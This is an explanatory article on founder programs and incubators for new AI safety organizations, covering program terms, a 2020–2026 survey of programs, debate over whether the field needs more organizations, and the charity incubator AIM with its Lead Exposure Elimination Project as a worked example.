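# Incubators and Founder Programs for New AI Safety Organizations

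## What founder programs do and the terms they use

Founder programs for AI safety help people start new organizations instead of joining existing ones. The new organizations may be charities or companies. AI safety here means work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as testing models, securing the computers they run on, and advising governments. The first notable program began in April 2020, and most of the others have opened since 2024.

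The venture capital firm Fifty Years runs 5050, a part-time course for scientists and engineers, and in 2025 it opened a version for AI researchers that works the same way. Participants bring technical skill and possibly an idea, and the firm helps them work out whether to found a company, and which one. Niccolo Cymbalist joined the original course while working at Tesla, and put his odds of starting a company beforehand at about 10%. Within weeks the founding team had quit their jobs, and they now work full time on Clippership, which builds autonomous sailboats for shipping. This account comes from a testimonial on the firm's website, which is likely to feature the more successful cases.

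"Founder program" is an umbrella term for incubators, accelerators and support given to founders one at a time. Each aims to create a working organization and does part of the work, such as choosing the problem, finding a co-founder or introducing funders. Several other institutions support some of the same people but don't take part in creating an organization.

A research fellowship pays a person to do research, usually under a mentor, without expecting them to start an organization. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, offered fellows in its autumn 2026 cohort $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The distinction between fellowships and founder programs is becoming less clear, since that cohort was the first with a track for founding and field-building.

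A grantmaker decides whether to fund a plan, and the applicant supplies both the plan and the team. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching the Transformative AI Fund, which promises to make grants early and quickly and to tolerate failure, partly because it thinks the field has too few organizations. A venture fund buys a stake in a company and hopes for a return. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, set up the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund to invest an initial $100,000 in each startup. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that Ralston also mentors the founders, so his fund, too, differs from a founder program only in degree.

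### Terms

An *incubator* helps people start an organization, often before they have a team or an idea. One example is Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that works only on AI safety. Its 2024 call, *AI Safety Incubation Program applications open*, offered participants the chance to find a co-founder during the program. An *accelerator* is a fixed-length program that helps existing teams move faster, usually in exchange for equity (shares in the company). Seldon Labs runs one in San Francisco, investing in five to ten AI security startups per batch and working with them in person for a few months.

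Programs use the words "incubator" and "accelerator" loosely, so applicants learn more from a program's admission terms than from its name. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, lists Seldon's accelerator under incubators. The Founders Residency at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, resembles an accelerator because it accepts only founders who have decided what to build, but it takes no equity.

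Programs also differ in what they choose first. An *idea-first* program picks the project and then looks for someone to found it. The Existential Security Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, worked this way on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent collapse. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* describes how the team cut a list of hundreds of ideas down to a few before seeking founders. A *founder-first* program picks the people and then helps them find a project. Entrepreneur First, an investor with a program in London, does this. Its co-founder, Clifford (2024), wrote in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, "We start with individuals, not companies." "Def/acc" is short for defensive acceleration, the idea of speeding up technologies that protect against threats faster than those that create them.

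A *founder in residence* is paid for a fixed period to explore an area and launch an organization in it. The large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, runs a similar program called the *Navigators Incubator*, which matches participants' existing salaries, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they study a problem and prepare a pitch. It is unclear whether this arrangement works. When Rethink Priorities sought money in 2023 to hire a founder in residence for 12 months, Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund replied that no breakout technology startup Chen knew of had begun that way. Ben Snodin, who led the Rethink Priorities team, thought charities might differ from startups and that a trial was worth running. In *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, Snodin later listed the model among promising approaches the team had not tried.

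The remaining terms concern money, and what a program may take credit for.

*Seed funding* is the first substantial grant or investment a new organization receives. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* aims for roughly $50,000 to $300,000 per nonprofit team. Luthien, a nonprofit from Catalyze's first program, builds software to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. It had a seed grant covering part of the $500,000 it wanted.

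*Runway* is how long an organization can operate on the money it has, roughly its cash divided by its monthly spending. Lyra Research, another participant that Catalyze Impact introduced, was looking for $100,000 to spend over six months. That would give it a runway of six months at about $16,700 a month, or three months if spending doubled.

A *SAFE*, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract by which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. It saves a new company from having to agree on a price for its shares when there is little to base one on. Most SAFEs include a cap, the highest company valuation at which the money converts into shares. Surplus, a San Francisco program for software startups, offers $100,000 at a "post-money" cap of $2 million. On a standard SAFE with those numbers, the investor's share just before the new round's money comes in is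 at least

$100,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 5%.

If the new investors value the company below the cap, the early investor gets a larger share. If they value it at $10 million, the early investor still gets the 5%, which the new shares then dilute.

A *fiscal sponsor* is an existing charity that receives and manages money for a project with no legal entity of its own. Anchor Research, also from Catalyze's first program, studies how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks. It relied on a fiscal sponsor in the United States while its legal form was still unsettled.

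*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. The companies in Seldon's first batch together raised more than $10 million. In reply to a commenter, Seldon's co-founder Esben Kran estimated that at least $565,000 of direct investment would not have come without the program, and he separately credited it with the success of one company's funding round. Kran is not a neutral judge, but even he credited the program with far less than the full $10 million. If Cymbalist's company had a 10% chance of being founded without 5050, that program's counterfactual impact was about 0.9 of a company.

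### The steps every program handles

Six jobs have to be done between a program's first advertisement and a functioning organization. An idea-first program chooses an idea before it selects founders, and a founder-first program does the reverse.

1. Idea. Someone has to decide what the organization will work on. A program can do the research itself, coach founders through the choice, or publish a list of things it would like to see. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* describes five, among them high-security data centers and tests of how AI systems respond to people in distress.

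2. People. The program has to attract candidates and choose among them. Constellation asks applicants what they are building and how they have tested the idea, takes references, and interviews the strong ones once or twice.

3. Match. Many people who could found something lack a partner. Co-founder matching means structured ways for strangers to test working together before founding jointly. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* gets around the problem of strangers by asking participants to bring a friend or colleague, then has the pair work on a real problem for five days.

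4. Support. This includes advice, introductions, office space and some kind of timetable, and the dose varies a lot. Sessions at 5050 take three to four hours a week and fit around a job or a doctorate. Constellation expects residents in the building at least three days a week for six months and has no curriculum at all.

5. Money. Founders need something to live on before any organization can pay them, and then seed funding for the organization itself. Entrepreneur First covers 12 weeks of living expenses and decides at the end whether to invest. Constellation pays for neither and expects most teams to have raised money already, though it will introduce those without any to funders who make grants of $250,000 and up.

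6. Follow-up. Entrepreneur First works with the companies it backs for another 12 weeks, until they are ready to raise a seed round. Coefficient Giving also plans for the people who end up with no project worth funding, and helps them find their next role. Some participants should finish by deciding not to found anything, and a program that makes no provision for them gives them a reason to press on with a weak idea.

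### Programs from 2020 to 2026

Two of the nine programs in the table below have ended. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project closed in May 2021 after a year of pilots. Its name comes from longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Rethink Priorities' team stopped seeking outside founders by default in December 2023.

Entrepreneur First ran a cohort of its def/acc stream in 2024, but it is unclear whether it will run another. Microsoft, which supplies computing credits to Entrepreneur First's startups, described the 2024 cohort, and the hardware security company TamperSec counts it among its supporters. *Founder Toolkit* still includes the stream, but a directory entry is weak evidence of future cohorts.

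The other programs all show signs of activity in 2026. Constellation closed applications on November 15 for a residency that starts in January 2027. Austin (2026) announced Surplus on June 12 in *Surplus*, and its first program was scheduled to end on October 16. Its organizer wrote in *Find funding fast* that the first batch had $1.5 million behind it, enough for ten investments of $100,000 with $500,000 left over. According to Granted AI, Halcyon Futures recruits established leaders and helps them launch organizations, providing support that includes seed funding and introductions to co-founders. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that it dates to 2023. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* shows that he is also a mentor on the founding track MATS opened this autumn.

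The latest evidence on Catalyze is Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, a March 2026 copy of Catalyze's program page, which puts its total at about 15 organizations and describes one-on-one support for founders. Seldon planned its second batch for January to April. Fifty Years announced its next AI cohort for March, and a notice from the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department gave February 15 as the deadline for 5050 applications (UW ECE, 2026). A government research agency pays for the course in Britain, where Imperial College London's *5050 Company Creation Programme for Researchers* invited applicants who had no company or idea for one.

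| Program | Dates | Model | Format and place | Money offered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project | 2020–21 | Pilots of several models, including a founder-first fellowship | 10 weeks, part-time | Stipend; chance to pitch for up to $100,000 | Closed May 2021 |
| Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team | 2023 | Idea-first | In-house team seeking outside founders | About $65,000 to start one project | Moved away from incubation in December 2023 |
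| Halcyon Futures | 2023– | One-at-a-time recruitment of leaders | San Francisco | Grants and investments | Active |
| Catalyze Impact | 2024– | Founder-first incubator | Cohort in London, winter 2024/25; since then one-to-one support | Stipend; access to a seed funding network | Active as of March 2026 |
| Entrepreneur First's def/acc cohort | 2024 | Founder-first, for-profit | London, 12 weeks plus 12 more for funded teams | Stipend, then $125,000 for 8% and $125,000 by SAFE | 2024 cohort over; later cohorts uncertain |
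| Fifty Years' 5050 AI | 2025– | Founder-first, for-profit | 13 weeks, part-time; San Francisco, Boston, London and remote | None; takes no equity | Next cohort announced for March 2026 |
| Constellation Incubator, now the Founders Residency | Next cohort January–July 2027 | Residency for founders with a settled plan | Berkeley, six months, three to six teams | None; takes no equity | Active; applications closed |
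| Seldon Labs | 2025– | For-profit accelerator | San Francisco, 5–10 teams | Upfront investment | Second batch planned for January–April 2026 |
| Surplus | 2026– | Incubator for software startups | San Francisco, 12 weeks, about 10 founders | $100,000 at a $2 million post-money cap | First program due to end October 16, 2026 |

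## Deciding whether the field lacks organizations

A founder program makes sense only if AI safety needs organizations that would not appear without it. The usual argument that it does has four premises:

1. Existing organizations and training programs turn away many people who could do useful work.
2. Existing organizations cannot grow fast enough to employ those people.
3. New organizations could employ them and get useful work out of them.
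4. A program can cause good new organizations to exist.

All four have to hold, and a long queue of rejected applicants is evidence only for the first.

### The case for more organizations

Marius Hobbhahn was the first to make the full argument, in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023). Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and was hiring for it. Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many people able to contribute as there were places for them. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the high one adds people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn admitted having no solid method and based the guess on applications to Apollo, rejections at other organizations and training programs, and conversations with people who were hiring.

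Hobbhahn also argued that starting new organizations has little downside. Most of these people would otherwise do no safety work, and some would join teams that make AI more capable. Independent research is a poor substitute because few people with a family or an established career will accept the risk. Even if more than half of the new organizations failed, their staff could take what they had learned to one that survived.

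Whether the field lacks organizations depends partly on how much and how fast it should grow. Hobbhahn put the field at 100 to 500 full-time staff, compared it with the 130,000 people of the Manhattan Project and the 400,000 of the Apollo program, and concluded that it had to grow about a thousandfold. He wanted it to grow tenfold every two years and thought this would probably take new organizations, because a handful of existing ones could manage tenfold growth only every four years.

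Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, returned to the subject in November 2025 with *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd attributes the shortage to status, arguing that researchers tend to get more prestige, more pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders do, so potential founders become researchers or leave the field. Kidd reported that applications to be a MATS mentor were growing 2.2x a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8x, while "deployed research talent" grew only 1.25x. It is unclear whether the last figure covers the whole field or only the people MATS places.

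Kidd then asked what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. A field that grows by a factor *g* each year becomes *g*⁸ times larger in eight years, so the yearly growth factor needed is the eighth root of the target multiple.

| Quantity | Growth per year | After eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed researchers | 1.25x | 6x |
| Kidd's lower target | 1.33x | 10x |
| Kidd's upper target | 1.78x | 100x |
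| Applications from fellows | 1.8x | 110x |
| Applications from mentors | 2.2x | 549x |

At the current rate, the field would miss even the lower target. But small changes in these rates make a large difference over time. An earlier copy of *AI safety undervalues founders* put the growth in mentor applications at 1.5x a year, which compounds to 26x over eight years instead of 549x.

Growing 100x in eight years means growing tenfold every four years, the pace Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organizations could manage. Kidd's target would therefore require new organizations only if the existing ones fell short, and a growth rate of 1.25x does not show whether they lack money, managers or suitable candidates. Kidd introduces the target with "if we want" and does not derive it. Both writers acknowledged a personal stake, having built organizations of the kind they were recommending.

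### How many capable people go unused

The number of applications is a poor measure of the number of capable people, because one person can send many. Suppose ten fellowships each receive 1,000 applications for 30 places. Each accepts 3% of its applicants, but if the same 1,000 people applied to all ten, 300 of them, or 30%, could get in. Hobbhahn's list of rejections has the same problem, because someone rejected by four organizations may appear in it four times. Applications can also rise because a program has become better known or pays more.

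Acceptance rates are low. At MATS, the rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, when about 7% of those who completed every stage were accepted. In spring 2026, Weronika Zurek reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants (*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2026). Yet many of these fellowships don't fill all their places. Zurek also heard that openings for generalists, such as operations staff, often draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organization's expectations.

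Programs have empty places despite receiving thousands of applications, which suggests that there are fewer qualified people than the number of applications would indicate. Programs may also be failing to recognize qualified applicants. Zurek thinks they are, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. If so, better selection is the cheaper remedy, and Zurek proposes that programs refer strong rejected candidates to one another.

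In the comments under Kidd's post, Kidd and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether MATS fellows were getting better or worse. Kidd said the bar had risen with every program for four years, and cited mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test. Habryka found it obvious that the median fellow had gotten worse, and said half of fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd called that claim incorrect. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth programs guessed that quality had slipped slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the fourth.

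Kidd and Habryka were partly using different standards for who counts as capable. Kidd says a growing number of MATS mentors want people who can run machine learning experiments, while Habryka wants people who understand the strategic problem. The surplus of capable people may be large by the mentors' standard but small by Habryka's, and someone planning an incubator has to decide which standard applies to founders.

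Habryka also worried that if a program attracts many people and rejects most of them, some will feel cheated and learn to game the selection, which makes everyone harder to judge. Kidd had seen little pressure of this kind at MATS and compared the danger to the one elite universities face, which suffer from it but survive.

### Whether existing organizations could employ them

Ben West raised the simplest objection in a comment under Hobbhahn's post. Most people who could found an organization could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and West's intuition was that they would do more good there. Companies tend to grow in proportion to their size, so large ones add more people. An organization of 200 that grows by a quarter hires 50 people, as many as ten new organizations with five people each.

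Hobbhahn replied that, at the pace organizations were then hiring, a manager could probably build a team faster in a new one. West asked why AI safety should differ from other industries in this way. Hobbhahn also argued that someone whose research plan differs from everyone else's may have nowhere to pursue it. This seems the better answer, but it justifies a few organizations with unusual plans, not a general expansion. Another commenter noted that many people live in countries without an AI safety organization and can't or won't move.

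Two years later, Habryka made a blunter version of West's objection, saying that anyone who just wants the field to grow can work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which "can consume tons of talent". But Habryka thinks that growth at many of these organizations would be quite bad for the world. Kidd thinks that safety work at Anthropic has some value, but that a great founder would add more by starting a research organization or training program. Neither offered figures, and they mostly disagree about whether safety teams inside AI companies make anyone safer.

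If a lack of money is limiting existing organizations, new ones will compete with them for funding. In 2023 Thomas Kwa reported that the Center for AI Safety was not hiring because it lacked funds, and that FAR.AI expected to hire only one research engineer in the following months. He later decided that the value of these organizations was too uncertain for their hiring limits to prove a funding shortage. Linch Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, expected that even with twice the donations the fund would favor independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations. Ajeya Cotra, who then handled technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that seed funding often led to complications, especially with young founders. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to do something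 else.

By 2026 a shortage of grantmakers had become a separate constraint. Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and have so little time that they pass up promising opportunities. A new organization takes longer to assess than an established one because it has no track record to check.

Some evidence suggests that established institutions can grow quickly when they have money. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team in the same period. These are small teams, and tripling a research organization of 100 would be much harder. One commenter under Hobbhahn's post suggested that an organization of that size could assign about 20 of its people to build a second one, and merge the two only once the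 new part worked. The new part would then have the name, contacts and mentors that a new organization lacks.

### Whether new organizations would do useful work

Hobbhahn's claim that little is lost by trying is convincing for a new organization's employees, who may have no other way into the field, but much weaker for its founders. Someone who can lead a research team usually has good alternatives, and Zurek found that senior people are scarce in nearly every kind of safety work. A new organization uses up some of that leadership to employ junior people, who are plentiful. This is worthwhile if the founder can make good use of more people, or different people, than an existing employer would have let them manage.

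Some critics think that research plans and people to lead them are scarcer than places to work. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead research by doing it. A new team could spend its first year or so copying and extending other people's work, or taking on projects that established organizations want done, before pursuing its own ideas. Joe Collman, who commented on Catalyze Impact's plans for an incubator, objected that this leaves out spending time on understanding the problem more deeply. A team with six months of funding cannot take that risk, because the organization will close if a risky line of thought fails. Collman thought that two years of guaranteed funding was a realistic minimum for six months of real exploration.

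Mentors are also scarce. Hobbhahn pointed out that every senior researcher was once junior, and that many capable mentors work at large AI companies where they have little reason to take on newcomers. More organizations may create more places to learn mentoring over several years, but in the short run each new team needs mentors before it produces any. Zurek describes employers who look for people able to work unsupervised because they have nobody to supervise new hires.

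Jeremy, a commenter on Kidd's post, argued that growth mostly produces work on the wrong problems, because it is hard to get other people to work on what matters rather than on something easier. Jeremy thought this had happened at MATS itself, but also called it the most impressively run organization they had come across. Kidd replied that MATS relies on a committee of experts to choose its mentors, and the two agreed to disagree. Habryka made a related argument that a young person encouraged to found a safety organization will, by default, end up selling training tasks to AI companies.

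A related complaint is that new organizations repeat what others already do. The field already has METR for evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) and Goodfire for interpretability (the study of how models work inside), and one commenter saw little point in a fifth evaluations company. In this view, people should found an organization to work on a problem that everyone else has missed, and they won't find one by asking funders and incubators what is missing. Kidd, however, counted only three or four evaluation organizations of a decent size, which have to cover many large and changing models and threats ranging from biological weapons to the manipulation of people. Kidd also knew funders and founders with long lists of things they wanted someone to build.

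Kidd seems right about evaluations, where there is more to test than a few teams can handle. The commenter's point holds better for research whose value is in the idea. In ordinary business, customers show whether a fifth company is needed by buying from it or not. Safety nonprofits have no such test, and another commenter noted that their feedback comes from funders, AI companies and local prestige instead. An organization can do well on all three without reducing any risk.

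Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks founding suits people who already have experience in the field. Founders constantly have to make hard judgments with no mentor to defer to, and they often get no clear signal when they are wrong. Nanda considers most attempts to found interpretability organizations doomed. He is happy for newcomers to team up with an expert, but he struggled to name a successful safety organization that lacked a highly experienced co-founder. When someone asked about Apollo, Kidd named its chief operating officer, who joined shortly after the start, but another commenter objected that this person's experience was not in AI safety. Apollo may be a counterexample, though one success is little evidence about the odds of succeeding without such a co-founder.

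Kidd's best reply was to cite Nanda's own career. Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when Kidd first invited him to mentor at MATS, and he went on to become one of the field's most influential mentors. By the end of the exchange, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, but still held that advocacy, product development and field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people) need other skills. Others answered that people who recruit or lobby for a field also have to understand it.

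### Whether a program can cause good ones to exist

Collman's comment appeared under Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, the call for expressions of interest that preceded its first cohort. It separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- A great world would have many more AI safety organizations. Collman agreed.
- If many new AI safety organizations start, the world will be better. Collman answered "maybe".
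- Intervening to help new ones start makes the world better. Collman answered "also maybe".

An incubator has to defend the claim that adding safety organizations would help. People often support it by claiming that a world that handled AI well would have many of them. But such a world might have hundreds of safety organizations because it had plenty of good ideas and able leaders, just as a town might have many restaurants because it is rich. Adding organizations would not supply the ideas or the leaders, and opening restaurants would not make a town rich.

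Even if new organizations do good on average, a program may not be the reason the good ones exist. Its founders might have started their organizations without it, or it might attract people whose ideas are easy to explain and fund, which Collman expected by default. Collman thought that organizations differ in impact by a couple of orders of magnitude and that some do harm. If so, most of a program's effect would come from changing the odds of a few extreme cases, and counting launches would not measure it. Collman still thought Catalyze's plan was a good idea and wanted Catalyze to collect as much data as possible.

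A commenter called Cleo added a reason to doubt the analogy with startup investing. Investors can back many companies that are likely to fail because they can lose no more than they invested, but the harm from a bad safety organization has no such limit. Kidd thinks serious harm is hard to cause, and knew of two companies with roots in AI safety that might have caused it, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety.

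Kidd also considered the objection that great founders succeed without help. Y Combinator has backed some great startups, and Kidd credits a workshop that Lightcone ran in the winter of 2021–22 with the connections that helped MATS grow. Neither example shows what would have happened without that support. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, although Kidd did little more than give a 15-minute talk in each program and offer to chat. Kidd expects that most of them were already interested in founding something. If so, the talk may achieve much of what a program can for such people, and a six-month incubator has to achieve more than the talk does.

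Programs may also attract the wrong people. One commenter described a spectrum from people who want to lead an army of researchers to "reluctant founders", who see work that needs doing and build a team only because they can't do it alone. The commenter trusted people nearer the reluctant end, and doubted that Kidd's proposals, which included raising founders' status, would attract them. Nanda thought founding already carried fairly high status once an organization had some momentum. Kidd pointed to the companies and nonprofits that Halcyon Futures had helped launch, including Goodfire and the research nonprofit Transluce. Habryka was much more pessimistic and offered a bet on how things would look in five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders as judges.

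### Evidence from 2026 on founders, leaders and generalists

Zurek looked for solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders and found none. Everything published on the question relied on anecdotes or reasoning from vague information, and no incubator Zurek knew of had reported a shortage of promising founders. Zurek guesses that people start a few tens of organizations a year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps just a few have much impact. Zurek leans toward thinking the field could use more founders, but considers it just as possible that it has enough founders and too little support.

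The evidence on leaders is slightly better. Zurek had heard of a few organizations that spent a long time searching for a leader. Such shortages are hard to see from outside because a researcher may fill the vacancy out of duty. In a 2024 survey, people who coordinate the effective altruism movement expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for. Much of AI safety's funding and staff has come from that movement, but the survey covered the whole movement, so its results may not hold for AI safety.

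The shortage of generalists looks real, particularly at senior levels. In 2023, Hobbhahn was no longer worried about hiring operations staff, having found plenty of good candidates. But Zurek's interviews with five senior operations professionals, along with unpublished data, suggest a shortage of people who could be a head of operations or chief of staff. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find candidates with only one of these qualities. One good head of operations might allow an organization to hire several more researchers. Zurek also thought there were almost no experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, but a reader pointed to the environmental, labor and civil rights movements, which employ tens of thousands of organizers, so part of the shortage may come from recruiting too narrowly.

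Zurek had been in the field for only four months. Zurek also warned that the review relied heavily on material from Kidd, MATS and Coefficient Giving's staff, so it cannot count as independent support for Kidd's argument.

The claim that the field lacks organizations is therefore unproven. There is better support for the narrower claim that it lacks experienced people to lead and run them. A program adds to the supply of such people when it recruits a seasoned manager from another industry, but if it persuades a research lead to leave an existing team, that team now has the shortage. The people running the program then need a specific reason to think the lead will be more useful in the new organization.

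### Data that would settle the matter

Most of the missing data would be cheap to collect, and programs already hold some of it.

- *Unused people.* Training programs could pool their records and count the distinct people who reached a final round, then check what they were doing a year later. If most had found safety work elsewhere, there would be little waste for new organizations to prevent.
- *Room to grow.* An annual census could record each organization's headcount, its long-standing vacancies and the reason for each. The latest careful estimate of the field's size that Zurek could find dates from 2023. Vacancies that stay open for lack of good candidates would count against the case for new organizations, while good candidates rejected for lack of managers would support it.
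- *Results of founding.* A register of every new safety organization could note what its founders did before, what they would have done instead, and what the organization had achieved after three years. Outside judges could rate the work, as in Habryka's proposed bet.
- *Supply of founders.* Incubators could publish how many applicants met their bar and how many places they had. If they routinely turn away founders they would have backed, more programs would help. If they struggle to fill a cohort, another incubator would compete for the same few people.

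## The charity incubator that safety programs copied

Charity Entrepreneurship has helped people start charities since 2018, mostly in global health and animal welfare. It now calls itself Ambitious Impact (AIM) and keeps the old name for its main program. When Catalyze Impact planned its first AI safety cohort, it described the program as similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's. AIM has traditionally started with charity ideas, which its own researchers choose.

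### How AIM chooses ideas

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* describes a funnel that the researchers run for one cause area at a time. They cap the hours for each stage, so they spend little time on ideas that fail a quick check.

| Stage | Ideas left | Staff hours | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None yet | About 250 | Set a benchmark, test the templates, read widely |
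| Generating ideas | 200–350 | 50 | Ask experts and organizations |
| Quick ratings | About 60 | 190 | Two researchers rate each idea separately, in 2–12 minutes |
| Sorting | About 15 | 130 | Half an hour each on evidence, difficulty and a rough cost model |
| Shallow reports | 5–10 | 150 | 5–10 hours per idea, including a search for contrary evidence |
| Deep reports | 2–4 | 700–900 | Full cost-effectiveness analysis, interviews, expert review |
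| Implementation reports | 2–3 | 5–30 | Practical advice for the founders |

The total comes to about 1,500 to 1,700 hours, and roughly half of that goes on the last five to ten ideas.

An idea first has to beat the benchmark, which for global health policy was five times the cost-effectiveness of the Against Malaria Foundation and other top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The researchers then look for ideas with few ways to fail, variety among the recommendations, good evidence and, last on their list, the highest expected value.

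### Selecting, training and funding founders

The application has five steps and takes up to ten hours. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare*, applicants fill in a short form, spend three hours comparing their career options, record an interview, spend three more hours on tasks that resemble a founder's work, and finish with an hour-long interview. According to its *Apply*, Charity Entrepreneurship looks for people who can lead under uncertainty and will change course when the evidence changes.

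In 2019, Charity Entrepreneurship accepted 17 of 145 applicants (12%), and 13 of them took part. Staff spent 213 hours on the selection, about 12.5 for each person accepted. Interview and test-task scores had a correlation of only about 0.2. Staff thought the two might measure different abilities, but a low correlation could also mean that one of them measures very little.

Competition has increased a lot since. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting* (2020) mentions "thousands of applications" for a round that produced five charities. AIM's page for its 2027 animal round doesn't give an acceptance rate. The closest comparable recent figure is from AIM's program for company founders, which chose 38 people from more than 3,000 applications, or about 1.3%.

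Ambitious Impact (AIM) most often rejects applicants to its Charity Entrepreneurship program because they have their own idea and AIM considers it weaker than the ones it recommends. The next reason it lists is too little experience running independent projects. For the September 2026 global health cohort, AIM accepted applications only from people who didn't already have an idea.

NGOBOX's *Applications Invited for Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* gives the traditional timetable. A book club starts about six weeks before the program. Participants then spend five weeks finding a co-founder and an idea, three weeks writing a proposal with that co-founder, and two weeks raising seed funding. They choose co-founders by working together on real projects, and they take classes in cost-effectiveness analysis, strategy, fundraising and measuring results. The program is mostly online,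 with two weeks in London.

According to a commenter on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, founders pitch to a circle of regular donors, who seem to give at least $10,000 a year each. Most new charities raise enough from them for about a year. AIM says about 95% of its projects receive seed funding, recently $150,000 to $190,000 each. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's co-founder and CEO Joey Savoie*, Savoie had put the average at £100,000 in 2025. Because so few projects go unfunded, AIM does most of the selecting itself, when it picks ideas and admits founders.

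AIM also gives new charities mentoring, operational help, and desks in London, and arranges a fiscal sponsor for them in the United States. Participants who don't found anything get two more months of stipend and help finding a job, often at another charity from the program.

### What AIM counts as success

AIM says it has launched more than 50 charities, which have raised over $68 million. Its page for applicants says the charities have reached 35 million people, while Ambitious Impact's *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities* says 75 million. AIM was already using the lower figure in 2024, so the applicant page may be out of date. "Reached" can also mean very little. Charity Entrepreneurship reports that one of the charities, Family Empowerment Media, has reached 20 million people in Nigeria with radio messages about family planning. Many of those listeners will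 have changed nothing in response.

AIM most wants its charities to become "field leaders", which rank among the most cost-effective in their area. It relies partly on outsiders to identify them. Animal Charity Evaluators, for example, has recommended two of AIM's farmed animal charities. AIM also tells funders that independent assessors have found its charities up to 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but that figure describes the best of them. Giving What We Can says in *AIM*, a guide for donors, that it knows of no direct evaluation of the incubator itself.

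AIM's trustees are also insiders. Ambitious Impact (2025) reported that they include founders who went through the program, a former AIM co-founder and a former senior employee. They know the program well, but several have a personal reason to think it works.

A funder cannot work out a success rate from the headline figures, because they leave out how many of the 50 charities have closed and how many became field leaders. The average of about $1.4 million raised per charity doesn't help much, because a few charities raise far more than the rest. One received $12.7 million in 2025 alone.

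AIM's headline figures don't include a cost per charity, but its current terms imply a minimum of roughly $170,000 to $240,000. Two founders who each draw $2,000 to $5,000 a month from February to July 2027 will cost $20,000 to $50,000, and their seed grant adds $150,000 to $190,000. This excludes what AIM spends on research, staff, travel and participants who don't start a charity.

### One charity from idea to result

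The charity that raised $12.7 million is the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), which campaigns against lead in paint. It is one of AIM's most successful charities, so it is an example of the procedure's best results.

In 2020 Charity Entrepreneurship's researchers listed 256 ideas for health and development policy and kept 31. They then spent two hours on each and ranked lead paint regulation first (*Top Health and Development Policy Charity Ideas We're Researching in 2020*, 2020). Some ideas did badly because the evidence was poor or because someone was already doing the work. Campaigns to inform voters about candidates, for example, had made no difference to voting across seven randomized trials. A small organization was already campaigning for access to pain relief, and the researchers thought it might make more sense for that organization to expand.

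Seven ideas went on to an 80-hour report. Charity Entrepreneurship's *2020 Top Charity Ideas* (2020) estimated a cost of $156 per "DALY-equivalent" for lead paint. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one lost year of healthy life, and the "equivalent" adds lost income converted into the same unit. Lead harms children's brains, which reduces their later earnings, but the researchers were unsure how strong that link was. They also didn't know how much lead exposure comes from paint, so they assumed 25%.

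The International Pollutants Elimination Network, which had already helped pass rules in more than 20 countries, questioned whether a new charity was needed. It said the main constraint was money, so supporting existing groups might be more effective. AIM replied that the network had no partner in some promising African countries, and recommended starting the charity.

Lucia Coulter and Jack Rafferty founded LEEP that year with a seed grant of $60,000, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Lead Exposure Elimination Project*. They began in Malawi, where they tested the main brands of paint and found lead levels that exceeded the country's existing standards. With their own model, they estimated the cost there at $14 per DALY-equivalent, with a 90% interval of $6 to $47, and calculated that it would fall to $7 if paint caused 35% of exposure. At their request, an outsider, Wahl, rebuilt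 the health part of an early version of the model. Wahl's *LEEP Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* reports a result within a factor of two of theirs, but Wahl later added that the two results might not be directly comparable.

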